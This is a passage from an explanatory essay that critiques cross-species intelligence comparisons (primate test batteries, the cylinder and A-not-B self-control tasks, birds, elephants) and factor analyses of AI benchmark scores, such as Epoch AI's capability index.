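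These are good replies to the suggestion that the apes were afraid or uncooperative, since either would also have lowered their physical scores. They don't rule out a lack of practice with human gestures, which would lower only the social scores. That possibility is worth taking seriously because, according to Herrmann and colleagues, dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, perhaps because people have bred them to live in human society. A high social score may therefore partly measure how attuned an animal is to humans.

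*Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* describes a related complaint from the primatologist Christophe Boesch, who thought researchers applied a double standard to culture by demanding proof that apes acquire local customs through imitation or teaching, but not demanding it for humans. Boesch and Michael Tomasello, one of the test battery's designers, were then co-directors of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig.

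### Monkeys and lemurs

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. If larger brains bring higher general intelligence, the apes should have done better throughout. Chimpanzees beat the macaques on space and both monkey species on causality, but the causality result came mainly from the stick task, which no monkey solved. Without that task, monkeys and apes did not differ significantly on causality. They did not differ on quantities, social learning or communication either. On theory of mind, the macaques scored higher than both ape species.

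Of the two monkey species, baboons scored 73% on transposition, about the same as chimpanzees, while macaques scored 39%, barely above guessing. Anyone who had tested only macaques would have concluded that monkeys are far worse than apes at this task.

Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, extended the comparison to three lemur species, whose ancestors split from those of monkeys and apes about 60 million years ago. Grey mouse lemurs are nocturnal and forage alone, while ring-tailed and ruffed lemurs live in groups. Chimpanzee and orangutan brains have more than 200 times the volume of mouse lemur brains. The table shows the percentage of correct responses, with causality scores averaged over the three tasks other than tool use.

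| Species | Animals | Brain volume (cm³) | Space | Quantities | Causality | Gaze following | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orangutan | 32 | 377 | 60 | 63 | 61 | 17 | 56 |
| Chimpanzee | 106 | 368 | 71 | 68 | 63 | 22 | 59 |
| Olive baboon | 5 | 167 | 69 | 66 | 61 | 33 | 82 |
| Long-tailed macaque | 10–13 | 64 | 54 | 67 | 62 | 57 | 62 |
| Ruffed lemur | 13 | 32 | 47 | 66 | 68 | 24 | 79 |
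| Ring-tailed lemur | 26–27 | 23 | 44 | 59 | 64 | 30 | 84 |
| Mouse lemur | 9–15 | 1.6 | 51 | 64 | 59 | 11 | 71 |

The seven species differed significantly in the physical domain but not in the social domain. In the physical domain, chimpanzees did better than all three lemur species, and orangutans did better than ring-tailed and mouse lemurs. The clearest differences were on the space scale, where chimpanzees and baboons did better than every lemur species. On the quantities scale, the only significant difference was between chimpanzees and ring-tailed lemurs. On the causality scale, with the stick task excluded, chimpanzees and ruffed lemurs scored higher than mouse lemurs.

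On the theory of mind scale, chimpanzees scored significantly lower than macaques and ring-tailed lemurs. Orangutans scored lower than baboons, macaques, ring-tailed lemurs and ruffed lemurs. The ring-tailed and ruffed lemurs scored higher mainly because of the intentions task. None of the three lemur species looked up significantly more often when the experimenter looked up than when there was no cue.

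In the intentions task, one of two cups contains food. A person repeatedly tries to lift that cup's lid, or reaches for the cup from behind a barrier, and the subject then chooses a cup. Ring-tailed lemurs chose correctly 84% of the time and the children 85%. But an animal can solve the task by choosing the cup nearest to the moving hand, without understanding what the person wants. Schmitt's and Fichtel's teams both consider this a possible explanation, though Fichtel's team finds it puzzling that the apes did not use the same cue.

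Species can also have similar averages in the social domain but different scores on its individual scales. Chimpanzees and ring-tailed lemurs both average about 36%, but the chimpanzees scored 10% for social learning, 57% for communication and 40% for theory of mind, while the lemurs scored 0%, 50% and 57%.

Brain size has no consistent relationship with the scores. Across the seven species, rank by brain volume correlates at 0.79 with rank on the space scale but at −0.64 with rank on the intentions task. Both figures are imprecise with only seven species, but together they make it hard to use this battery as evidence for one scale that rises with brain size. Fichtel and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for more specialised abilities, and do not claim that lemurs are generally equal to apes.

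### Ravens and parrots

Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted 15 of the tasks for eight hand-raised ravens, which made their choices with their beaks. They tested the ravens at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age and found no clear improvement after the first round. The ravens scored lower than both ape species on spatial tasks, similarly on quantities and theory of mind, and slightly lower on causality and on the communication tasks that allow guessing.

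The low space scores are surprising because ravens hide food and find it again, and other experiments have shown that they can track hidden objects. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food.

Eight ravens are too few to establish that ravens and apes are equal. On the causality tasks, the study's 95% interval for chimpanzees' odds of a correct choice runs from 10% lower than the ravens' odds to about two and a half times as high. If ravens choose correctly 60% of the time, for example, the chimpanzees' rate could be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

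Parrots did much worse. In *Primate cognition test battery in parrots*, Krasheninnikova, Berardi and colleagues (2019) found that four species performed at chance throughout, although Pika and colleagues mention a few exceptions on object permanence and rotation. Yet the parrots scored significantly worse than the previously tested primates on only one scale. If animals that seem to be guessing are hard to tell apart from primates, similar scores on the battery are very weak evidence of similar minds.

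The parrots' scores probably also underestimate their abilities. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) describes an experiment in which the same four species gave up food they could have eaten immediately for a token they could exchange for better food. In another experiment, a grey parrot named Griffin waited up to 15 minutes for more nuts. Pika and colleagues point out that the two people who tested the ravens had raised them by hand, whereas the parrots' experimenters had not raised the parrots, and some of the assistants were strangers to them.

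### Similar minds or blunt tests

Guessing makes species look more alike than they are. Suppose an animal knows where the food is on a share k of the trials and picks at random on the rest. If a random pick succeeds with probability c, its expected score is

score = c + (1 − c)k.

If an animal guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, half of its guesses will be right when there are two cups. A 40-point difference in how often two animals know the answer then becomes a 20-point difference in their scores. With three cups, it becomes a 27-point difference. On this simple model, assuming three cups, chimpanzees' score of 71% on space means they knew the answer on 57% of trials, and ring-tailed lemurs' 44% means they knew it on 16%. Random guesses also add noise to the scores.

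Other tasks are too hard to separate most of the species. None of the 18 monkeys could rake in food with the stick, and only one lemur could. No lemur or macaque copied the demonstrated way of opening a tube, and one baboon did so once. Scores this low can't show whether monkeys and lemurs differ in ability. The easiest memory task has the opposite problem, because chimpanzees scored 95% on it and a species with a better memory could barely outscore them.

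The animals may have failed for reasons other than cognition. Using the stick requires a precise grip, which monkeys and especially lemurs lack. In the social learning task, the animals also had to handle a tube or stick and learn from a human. Wild long-tailed macaques have local traditions of handling stones, so they can apparently learn from other macaques. Ring-tailed lemurs follow the gaze of other lemurs, but in the battery they did not follow a human's.

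How well a species appears to perform can depend on the format of the task. *Common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus) excel in a one-trial spatial memory test* reports that the same monkeys perform poorly in a classical memory task. It also cites an experiment in which apes remembered the location of food less well as the delay grew from two minutes to four hours, but better again after 24 hours. The apes evidently still had the information when they failed to use it.

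Small samples make it even harder to find differences. Baboons averaged 69% on the spatial tasks and macaques 54%, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. But the difference was not significant in Fichtel's comparison of seven species, which corrected for comparing 21 pairs of species. Larger samples are possible outside laboratories. *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control* reports using portable equipment to test 119 free-ranging Japanese macaques on a modified battery of eight tasks, though not every monkey took every task.

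The battery can detect large differences, such as the children's lead in social learning and the chimpanzees' lead over lemurs on space, but it could easily miss moderate ones. Guessing shrinks the gap between two species without reversing their order, so it doesn't explain why lemurs beat chimpanzees on the intentions task. That result must have another cause, such as a real ability or a habit of choosing the cup nearest to a hand.

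### Macphail's hypothesis

A more radical explanation for the similar scores is Macphail's view that nonhuman vertebrates do not differ in intellect. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) explains that, on this view, differences in test scores come from contextual variables, such as the apparatus, the animal's senses and its motivation.

Test failures can't easily refute this hypothesis, because some feature of the test's context could have caused any failure. Researchers could in principle rule this out by varying every feature, but in practice there are too many. Designing a suitable version for each species doesn't solve the problem, because the species would no longer be taking the same test.

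Bastos and Taylor think newer evidence nevertheless refutes Macphail. Great apes, parrots and members of the crow family can find food after someone moves it inside a closed container. Several other mammals, including four species of lemur, succeed only when they can see the food as it moves. Because they pass this easier version, poor eyesight or a lack of interest in the food probably doesn't explain why they fail the harder one.

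Bastos and Taylor add that contextual variables should make comparisons harder between more distantly related species, because their senses and habits differ more. But apes and parrots, whose lineages separated about 300 million years ago, succeed at this task while closer relatives of each group fail.

In Fichtel's study, ruffed lemurs found food that had been moved while hidden 48% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. All three lemur species beat chance in a control version of the same task.

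Errors can reveal differences that don't show up in total scores. In one experiment, a person drew a hidden sample from each of two jars of rewarding and unrewarding objects, and the animal chose between the samples. Great apes and New Zealand parrots called kea compared the proportions in the two jars. Capuchin monkeys seemed only to avoid the jar with more unrewarding objects. These two methods often lead to the same choice, so researchers had to use jars for which the choices would differ.

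The evidence against Macphail still does not support ranking species on a single scale, because some of the differences that Bastos and Taylor describe are specific to one ability. For instance, crow species that store food do better than their non-storing relatives on a spatial memory task, but not on a similar task with colours.

### When two species change places

Amici and colleagues tried to measure how much of the difference between species is general and how much is specific to a domain. Their analysis included 99 animals from seven species: chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. In 17 tasks covering four domains, the animals had to hold back an impulse, remember where food was after 30 seconds or 30 minutes, follow cups that swapped places, or pull the cloth or string that supported food.

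The team argues from reversals of rank between species. If a single ability determined performance and more of it always helped, a species with more of it could never score lower on any task than a species with less. One genuine reversal would therefore show that some separate abilities exist. In these data, capuchins did better than macaques at pulling in food and holding back impulses, but macaques did better at following the cups.

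When two species swap ranks between tasks, the reversal counts against a single scale only if it is reliable and reflects cognition. Noise, clumsy hands or unfamiliarity with people can also cause a swap. Even a genuine reversal shows only that a general ability does not fully explain the results. People also have particular strengths, yet their scores on different tests correlate. Amici and colleagues point out that reversals are so common that separate abilities must exist, and that the open question is how much of the variation a common factor explains.

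Their best model gave the following breakdown:

- 17% of the variance came from species doing better or worse across all domains.
- 17% came from species doing better or worse in particular domains.
- 66% was error, including chance variation in tasks that often had only a few trials.

Including lasting differences between individuals of the same species added less than 4%. When the team instead analysed the rank order of species averages, which contain less noise, the general share rose to 24% and the domain-specific share to 32%.

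These shares imply how often two species should change places from one domain to another. If the general and domain-specific parts are equally large, species' true levels in any two domains correlate at 17/(17 + 17), or 0.5. If those levels are also normally distributed, the chance that two species change places is arccos(0.5)/π, or one third. With no general part, it would be one half. For it to be one in ten, the general part would have to make up about 95% of the differences between species. The estimates are imprecise, but raising the general share by its standard error of 9 points only lowers the chance to about 30%, and reducing the share by as much only raises it to about 40%.

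General ability plays a much smaller role here than the 85% and 65% from compiled scores suggest. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of species. Amici's sample has no lemurs, and its species were among the best in Deaner's ranking, which leaves less general variation to find. Amici and colleagues doubt that this explains the disagreement, because a more uniform sample might also have made a general factor easier to detect. Their other explanations are more convincing. Deaner's table had few ranks for most genera, which makes particular strengths hard to see, and it included tool use and learning to tell objects apart, which great apes are especially good at.

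Amici's own estimate also has a weakness, because different people tested different species and four of the six experimenters worked in only one domain. If one of them was better at getting gorillas to concentrate, for example, the gorillas would appear to have a special strength in that person's domain. To check for this, the team re-analysed the three monkey species, which had all worked with the same experimenter, and the domain-specific share was still 13%.

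## One self-control test given to dozens of species

Test batteries that take hours per animal rarely cover more than a few species. For *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), MacLean, Hare and colleagues used two short tasks and tested 567 animals of 36 species, including 23 primates, seven birds, dogs, elephants and gerbils. According to Yong's *This is How You Study The Evolution of Animal Intelligence* (2014), 58 scientists at 25 institutes took part. They all followed the same procedures, which makes the study the clearest attempt so far to place many species on one scale.

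The cylinder task tested 439 animals from 32 species. An animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube that lies on its side and is open at both ends. The experimenter then replaces the opaque tube with a transparent one. The animal can now see the food in front of it but still has to go round to one of the ends to reach it. If it bumps into the front of the tube first, it fails the trial, although it still gets to eat the food. Its score is the percentage of ten trials that it passes.

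In the A-not-B task (344 animals, 27 species), an animal finds food in container A three times in a row. The experimenter then hides food in A again and, while the animal watches, moves it to container B. A third container stands between them and never holds food. An animal that goes back to A fails. Each animal gets one test trial.

After a correction for ancestry, scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.53 across the 23 species tested on both. With that correlation, about two thirds of species pairs would rank in the same order on both tasks. MacLean and colleagues averaged the two scores into one.

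Absolute brain volume predicted performance best. It accounted for 43 to 60% of the variance in the cylinder and combined scores, while brain volume relative to body size accounted for only 3% of the variance in the combined score. Among primates, absolute volume accounted for 55 to 68% and relative volume for 18 to 30%. Group size did not predict the scores, contrary to a popular theory that primate intelligence evolved to handle social life, but primates that eat more kinds of food did better. Yong reports that brain volume and breadth of diet together explained about 82% of the variation in the primates' scores.

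The A-not-B results are much less reliable. With one trial each for about 13 animals per species, a species with a true success rate of 50% could easily score anywhere from 25% to 75%. Asian elephants, which have the largest brains in the sample, scored lowest, and brain volume predicted A-not-B scores well only after the team left them out. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025) report in *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* that all five elephants tested failed. Five animals choosing at random among three containers would all fail 13% of the time.

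### Small brains with high scores

Only seven of the 36 species were birds, and none belonged to the crow genus, *Corvus*. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, 2016). The ravens made no mistakes, and neither did the chimpanzees, whose brains are about 25 times as large. Jackdaws scored higher than gorillas, whose brains are more than 90 times as large.

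Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, then tested great tits, songbirds that weigh less than 20 grams. The 11 birds that had lived with a transparent cylinder for two days before training scored 80%, and the 22 without that experience scored 61%. The table compares these results with some of the original ones. Its brain volume for great tits covers only the forebrain, so their whole brains are somewhat larger.

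| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct on the cylinder task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 490 | 94 |
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 100 |
| Gray wolf | 127 | 77 |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 | 80 |
| Capuchin monkey | 67 | 96 |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100 |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92 |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97 |
| Western scrub jay | 2.9 | 77 |
| Song sparrow | 1.1 | 27 |
| Zebra finch | 0.4 | 52 |
| Great tit, used to a transparent cylinder | 0.4 | 80 |
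| Great tit, not used to one | 0.4 | 61 |

*Inhibitory control in teleost fish* reports that guppies matched most of the mammals and birds on an adapted version of the task, and that only monkeys and apes clearly did better.

Ravens and chimpanzees both reached the maximum score, so a harder test might still reveal a difference in ability. But the birds' results do rule out absolute brain volume as a general predictor. When Kabadayi and colleagues analysed the ten bird species together, those with larger brains did better, as among primates. Brain volume therefore helps to rank species within each group, but a bird can match a primate whose brain is far larger.

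### Why parrots did poorly

Neuron counts may explain the scores better than brain volume does. Birds pack neurons much more densely than mammals do, and a later analysis found that scores on the cylinder task roughly followed the number of neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex. Large parrots have brains at least as big as crows' brains, with neurons packed about as densely, so by neuron count they should have scored about as well.

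For *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017), Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues tested 38 hand-raised parrots of four species. The birds scored 45% on average. The team then rewatched the videos and counted a touch as a failure only if the bird had aimed it at the food.

| Species | Birds | Correct if any touch is a failure (%) | Correct if only touches aimed at food are failures (%) |
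|---|---|---|---|
| Great green macaw | 9 | 59 | 77 |
| Blue-throated macaw | 13 | 51 | 67 |
| African grey parrot | 8 | 34 | 35 |
| Blue-headed macaw | 8 | 33 | 36 |

For two of the species, the stricter definition of an error raised the score by 16 to 18 points. In the last five trials, none of the great green macaws' errors were attempts to reach the food. The macaws may have been exploring the tube or getting bored, and touching it carried no penalty. The other two species did try to reach through the tube's wall, but all of those birds were about a year old, so their inhibition may not have finished developing. Human infants have trouble reaching around transparent barriers until they are about a year old.

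The parrots also improved quickly, and great green macaws were almost perfect from about the sixth trial. This is a problem for the score, because an animal that fails until it works out the tube and then always succeeds loses ten points for each early failure. If the great tits followed that pattern, their scores of 61% and 80% would correspond to about four early failures and about two. Kabadayi and colleagues warn that the task may compare how fast species learn instead of how well they inhibit an impulse. Four of the seven bird species in the original data also improved significantly over the ten trials, and in another study song sparrows reached perfect scores after about 50 trials.

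Success may also depend on how well the animal transfers what it learned with the opaque tube to the transparent one. Experiments on marmosets found that this transfer relies on different brain regions from inhibition. Ravens could have scored 100% because they are good at transfer, inhibition, or both.

### Experience, feeding habits and bodies

Comparing species requires a task with similar ecological validity for each, meaning that it resembles problems they all meet outside the test. When the original results came out, the psychologist Richard Byrne told Yong the tasks were so simple that prior experience and abilities unrelated to cognition were unlikely to matter much. In the great tit experiment, however, prior experience mattered a lot.

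Isaksson and colleagues divided 33 wild-caught great tits into three groups of 11. For two days before training, one group had a flat transparent wall in the cage, one had a transparent cylinder without food, and one had neither. The wall made no difference, so the team pooled that group with the untreated birds. The cylinder raised the average score by 19 points, enough to move great tits from outside the original top ten to level with rhesus macaques. Two days with the cylinder presumably did not change the birds' self-control.

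This finding also affects how to interpret the crow and parrot results. Kabadayi's crows had grown up with transparent objects, including, according to Isaksson and colleagues, open-ended pieces of plastic bottles. The parrots had spent two months of earlier tests behind a flat plastic panel. Kabadayi and colleagues thought this gave the parrots enough experience, but a flat panel did not help the great tits. Some of the gap between crows and parrots could therefore come from their different experience with transparent objects. But experience does not explain everything. *Blue tits are outperformed by great tits* reports that blue tits did worse than great tits and that experience did not improve their scores.

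Feeding habits also affect scores. Great tits naturally hesitate in front of food, often turning back just before they reach a feeder because a hawk might appear. Parrots explore objects with their beaks and tongues, which counts as failure in the cylinder task. Loyant and colleagues suggest that following and using hands may come more naturally to primates, which forage with theirs, than to animals that feed with a mouth or beak. Training in following a human hand can greatly improve A-not-B scores, as the earlier experiment with New Caledonian crows showed.

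Elephants are the clearest case of a species that the A-not-B task may not suit. The task requires them to watch a person move food, but they rely more on smell, hearing and touch than on sight, and they do not follow human pointing. Hope, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task*, designed a different test for 16 elephants in Thailand. The elephants first learned to reach a trunk around an opaque box to an opening at the top or bottom. They then got a transparent box with small holes in the front, so they could see and smell the food directly ahead.

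The elephants were no slower with the transparent box. After first touching the box, they took 1.5 seconds to find the opening on the last opaque trial and 1.2 seconds on the first transparent one. This could mean excellent inhibition, but Hope and colleagues point out that the sight and smell of the food may not have tempted the elephants enough. An animal that has no urge to reach straight ahead can pass without inhibiting anything.

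A second test did provoke an impulse. When the researchers turned the box so that the opening was on a new side, the average time rose from 2.2 to 8.2 seconds, then fell over the next few trials. The elephants could evidently give up a habit they had just learned, which is roughly what the A-not-B task is supposed to test. These times can't be converted into a score on the 2014 scale, but they make it hard to believe that elephants belong at the bottom of it.

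### Whether it is self-control

Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objected to calling the 2014 tasks tests of self-control. Beran defines self-control as getting a more valuable outcome by tolerating a longer delay or making a greater effort. A test of it must offer two known options, such as one marshmallow now or two later. The animal must prefer one of them when all else is equal, and that option must take more time or effort to get. The cylinder task offers no smaller reward for acting at once, so the animal has nothing to give up. In Beran's view, both 2014 tasks measure a form of behavioural inhibition, which is broader than self-control and often less demanding.

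The name "self-control" matters because MacLean and colleagues justified their choice of ability partly with human research linking self-control to health, income and school results. Those links don't automatically extend to performance on the cylinder task. The four parrot species that averaged 45% on that task still showed self-control in another test, where they gave up food for tokens.

Beran preferred a study by Jeffrey Stevens, published the same year, of how long 13 primate species would wait for a larger reward. Absolute brain size again helped predict performance, while relative brain size and group size did not. But Stevens combined brain size with body mass, lifespan and home range in a single factor. Small animals use energy faster and die sooner, so they may simply lose more by waiting.

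Even within behavioural inhibition, a species' position depends heavily on the task. Loyant and colleagues found that great apes scored close to the maximum on both the cylinder and A-not-B tasks but only 24% on the swing-door task. In that task, food sits behind one of two doors, and pushing that door knocks the food out of reach, so the animal has to use the other one. Capuchins scored 96% on the cylinder task but failed the swing-door task completely. The swing-door task may depend more on understanding causes than on inhibition, but the same doubt applies to the cylinder task.

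### A claim about monkeys and apes

In 2025 Dunbar and Shultz re-analysed the data to test a proposal that only monkeys and apes have self-control, because only they have a brain region called the frontal pole. On the A-not-B task, monkeys and apes were the only group to score significantly above the 33% expected from guessing. On the cylinder task, the major groups did not differ significantly. Dunbar and Shultz think the A-not-B task measures strategic self-control and the cylinder task does not, so they concluded that only monkeys and apes have strategic self-control among the animals tested so far.

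The evidence is too thin for that conclusion. Judging from the statistics, the A-not-B comparison included 14 species of monkeys and apes, but only six of lemurs and their relatives, three of birds and one of rodents. A chance-level score also doesn't mean that the animals were guessing. An animal that remembers where the food went but can't resist its habit always returns to A and scores zero. If a third of a species' members resist the habit and the rest give in, the species averages 33%, the same as if they had all guessed.

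Dunbar and Shultz also report that inhibition tasks do not correlate across species. But their comparison of the cylinder and A-not-B tasks uses only four species, whereas the original correlation of 0.53 was based on 23 species.

They also write that the link between inhibition and brain size is significant only in monkeys and apes, citing the 2014 paper. But that paper compared all primates, including lemurs, with all other animals. Outside the primates, brain volume did not significantly predict A-not-B scores, though it accounted for 24% of their variance in the eight species other than elephants. On the cylinder task, species with larger brains scored significantly higher outside the primates too.

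### What one task can show

Any single test ranks species, because it gives each one a score. Whether that ranking reflects a general ability depends on whether other tests produce a similar one. The cylinder task alone can't settle this, however many species take it, so adding the crows, tits and parrots extended the ranking without making it more general.

MacLean and colleagues made some of the necessary comparisons. They found that scores on their two tasks were correlated, and that primate species with higher scores had more reports of innovation, tool use, social learning and deception. Those species also ranked higher on the general factor that Reader's team had calculated from such reports. Experience with plastic can't explain this agreement, because the field reports don't involve transparent tubes. The agreement suggests that the scores of primate species reflect something broader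 than the two tasks, even though scores on inhibition tasks correlate only weakly among individuals of one species.

The species averages also seem stable. When different researchers tested separate populations of the same species, their averages correlated at 0.95 for the cylinder task (five species) and 0.87 for the A-not-B task (six species).

MacLean and colleagues can therefore still claim that primate species with larger brains do better on these two tasks, and that absolute brain volume predicts this better than relative volume does. The experiments compiled by Deaner's team also support this. The claim does not extend to a scale that includes both birds and primates, and MacLean and colleagues had warned that results mostly from primates might not generalise. MacLean also told Yong that tests of other skills would probably give different results, and that group size might matter more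 for social learning.

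## Factor analyses of AI benchmark scores

Animal researchers usually have to choose between giving many tests to a few species and giving one test to many. Researchers who study large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rarely face that choice, because they can use a computer to test thousands of models on thousands of questions. Each row in their tables is a model instead of an animal, and each column is a benchmark instead of a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, such as school arithmetic, programming exercises or exam questions in law and medicine. Researchers correlate the columns and extract a first component or factor, as animal researchers do for mice.

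### The size of the factor

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard. They kept 591 after removing models with very similar scores or names, because many were near-copies of one another. The models' scores on 12 tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac give an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests.

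Later analyses also found a general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance in the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks.

These figures are far higher than those for animals. The average correlation within animal species was 0.185. Across twelve tests, a correlation that size would produce a first component explaining 25% of the variance, compared with 75% for an average correlation of 0.73.

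Much of that gap could come from noise. The AI tests had a median reliability of 0.97, partly because half of them had more than 300 questions, so correcting the 0.73 for noise raises it only to 0.75. If the models' scores were as noisy as those of animals with a repeatability of 0.28, that 0.75 would fall to 0.21 (0.75 × 0.28), close to the animal average. The comparison is rough, because reliability here means agreement among a test's questions, not among repeated sessions. But it means the raw figures can't show that abilities are more closely linked in AI models than in animals.

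Measurement noise explains only part of the gap between humans and AI models. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for this would raise the average correlation between human subtests to about 0.6, still below the models' average of 0.75.

The AI tests were also narrow. None tested spatial ability, and nine of the twelve came from a single collection of multiple-choice exams called MMLU. The ethics, health and miscellaneous knowledge tests were nearly redundant, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. Yet the lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam. Labels borrowed from human testing are evidently a poor guide to which AI scores correlate.

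Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities below the general factor, but that model gave impossible results, and a single factor fitted poorly. They settled on a model with a general factor, a second factor for knowledge and reading, and extra correlations within three pairs of tests. The 66% comes from this adjusted model, but the positive correlations don't depend on it.

### Four periods, 22 models

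Krakauer argues that the general factor rose, then fell with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Krakauer bases this on the four groups of models mentioned earlier, which are divided by release date. All the models took the same four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The last column gives the estimated share of variance that the first component would account for if the four scores were unrelated.

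| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Second component | First component if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 21% | about 72% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 6% | about 50% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 10% | about 50% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 35% | about 60% |

Krakauer argues that all abilities rose together at first because every laboratory followed the same approach, training larger models on more text. Laboratories then began to specialise. In the last period, a second component seems to separate models that reason at length from those that rely on stored knowledge.

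The table has too few models to establish this. Three models can differ along only two dimensions, so the first component would account for at least half of the variance whatever their scores. The 64% in the last period is about what four models with unrelated scores would produce. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test and calls the second component suggestive.

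In the two middle periods, the first component explains well more of the variance than chance would predict, but the drop from 92% to 80% between them is uncertain. With eight models, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.98, and with seven models, a correlation of 0.73 has one from about zero to 0.96.

Even if the fall is real, benchmark saturation could explain it without specialisation. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, their scores hardly differ, and small differences correlate weakly with anything else. By the last period, leading models were close to the maximum on some of these four benchmarks. Krakauer describes this problem but attributes the fall to changes in how laboratories build models.

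Krakauer also reports trade-offs between abilities. After subtracting the first component from the 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction produces negative correlations. When five benchmarks have nearly equal loadings, as these do, each model's five remainders must add up to almost zero, so a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. If the remainders vary equally, their correlations average −1/4. So the observed average is not evidence that getting better at mathematics makes a model worse at programming.

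### One number for every model

Component analysis needs a fairly complete table, but old models rarely take new benchmarks and new models rarely take old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way around this for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fills only a fifth of the table. They gave each model one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, D, and another for its slope, α. The predicted score is

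score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The fitting procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

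OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, has an estimated capability of 1.60, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5, from 2025. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, their predicted scores would be 17%, 59% and 93%. All three would score close to 100% on a much easier benchmark and close to zero on a much harder one, which is why no single benchmark can track progress for long.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a capability index that sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calls the scale linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But that equality comes from the choice of curve. Suppose we replace every capability and difficulty with new numbers, C′ = eᶜ and D′ = eᴰ. The same predictions then follow from

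score = C′ᵅ/(C′ᵅ + D′ᵅ).

No benchmark result can be evidence for one version over the other. In the original units, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 1.14 times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. In the new units, the ratio is 1.94. The models are in the same order in both versions, but the distances between them depend on a conventional choice of units, just as the distances between animals depend on whether their performance is measured in problems per hour or seconds per problem.

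The weights are partly a convention too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence without changing the questions.

The single number nevertheless predicts scores well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The exceptions suggest that laboratories have different priorities. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

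### The second component

Greg Burnham looked for such exceptions in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from similar models. The first component explained about half of the variance, much less than Krakauer's 90%. If the analysis gave every benchmark equal variance, a share of half implies an average correlation between benchmarks below 0.5, no higher than in human tests.

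The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Its largest positive weights were on multi-step tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work. Ho and colleagues describe this side of the profile as strong coding. The negative weights were on understanding images and video and on very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest, hence the name "Claudiness". The models date from 2024 and 2025, and a laboratory can change its priorities, so the profile may not describe its current models.

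A different analysis of Epoch AI's data also found that models' ranks were somewhat more consistent across benchmarks of the same kind. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between models' ranks on pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This small difference suggests a strong general factor with some specialisation. Epoch AI has since added separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

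### Model size and rival structures

Large language models differ greatly in size, measured by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Larger models tend to do better on nearly every task. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor.

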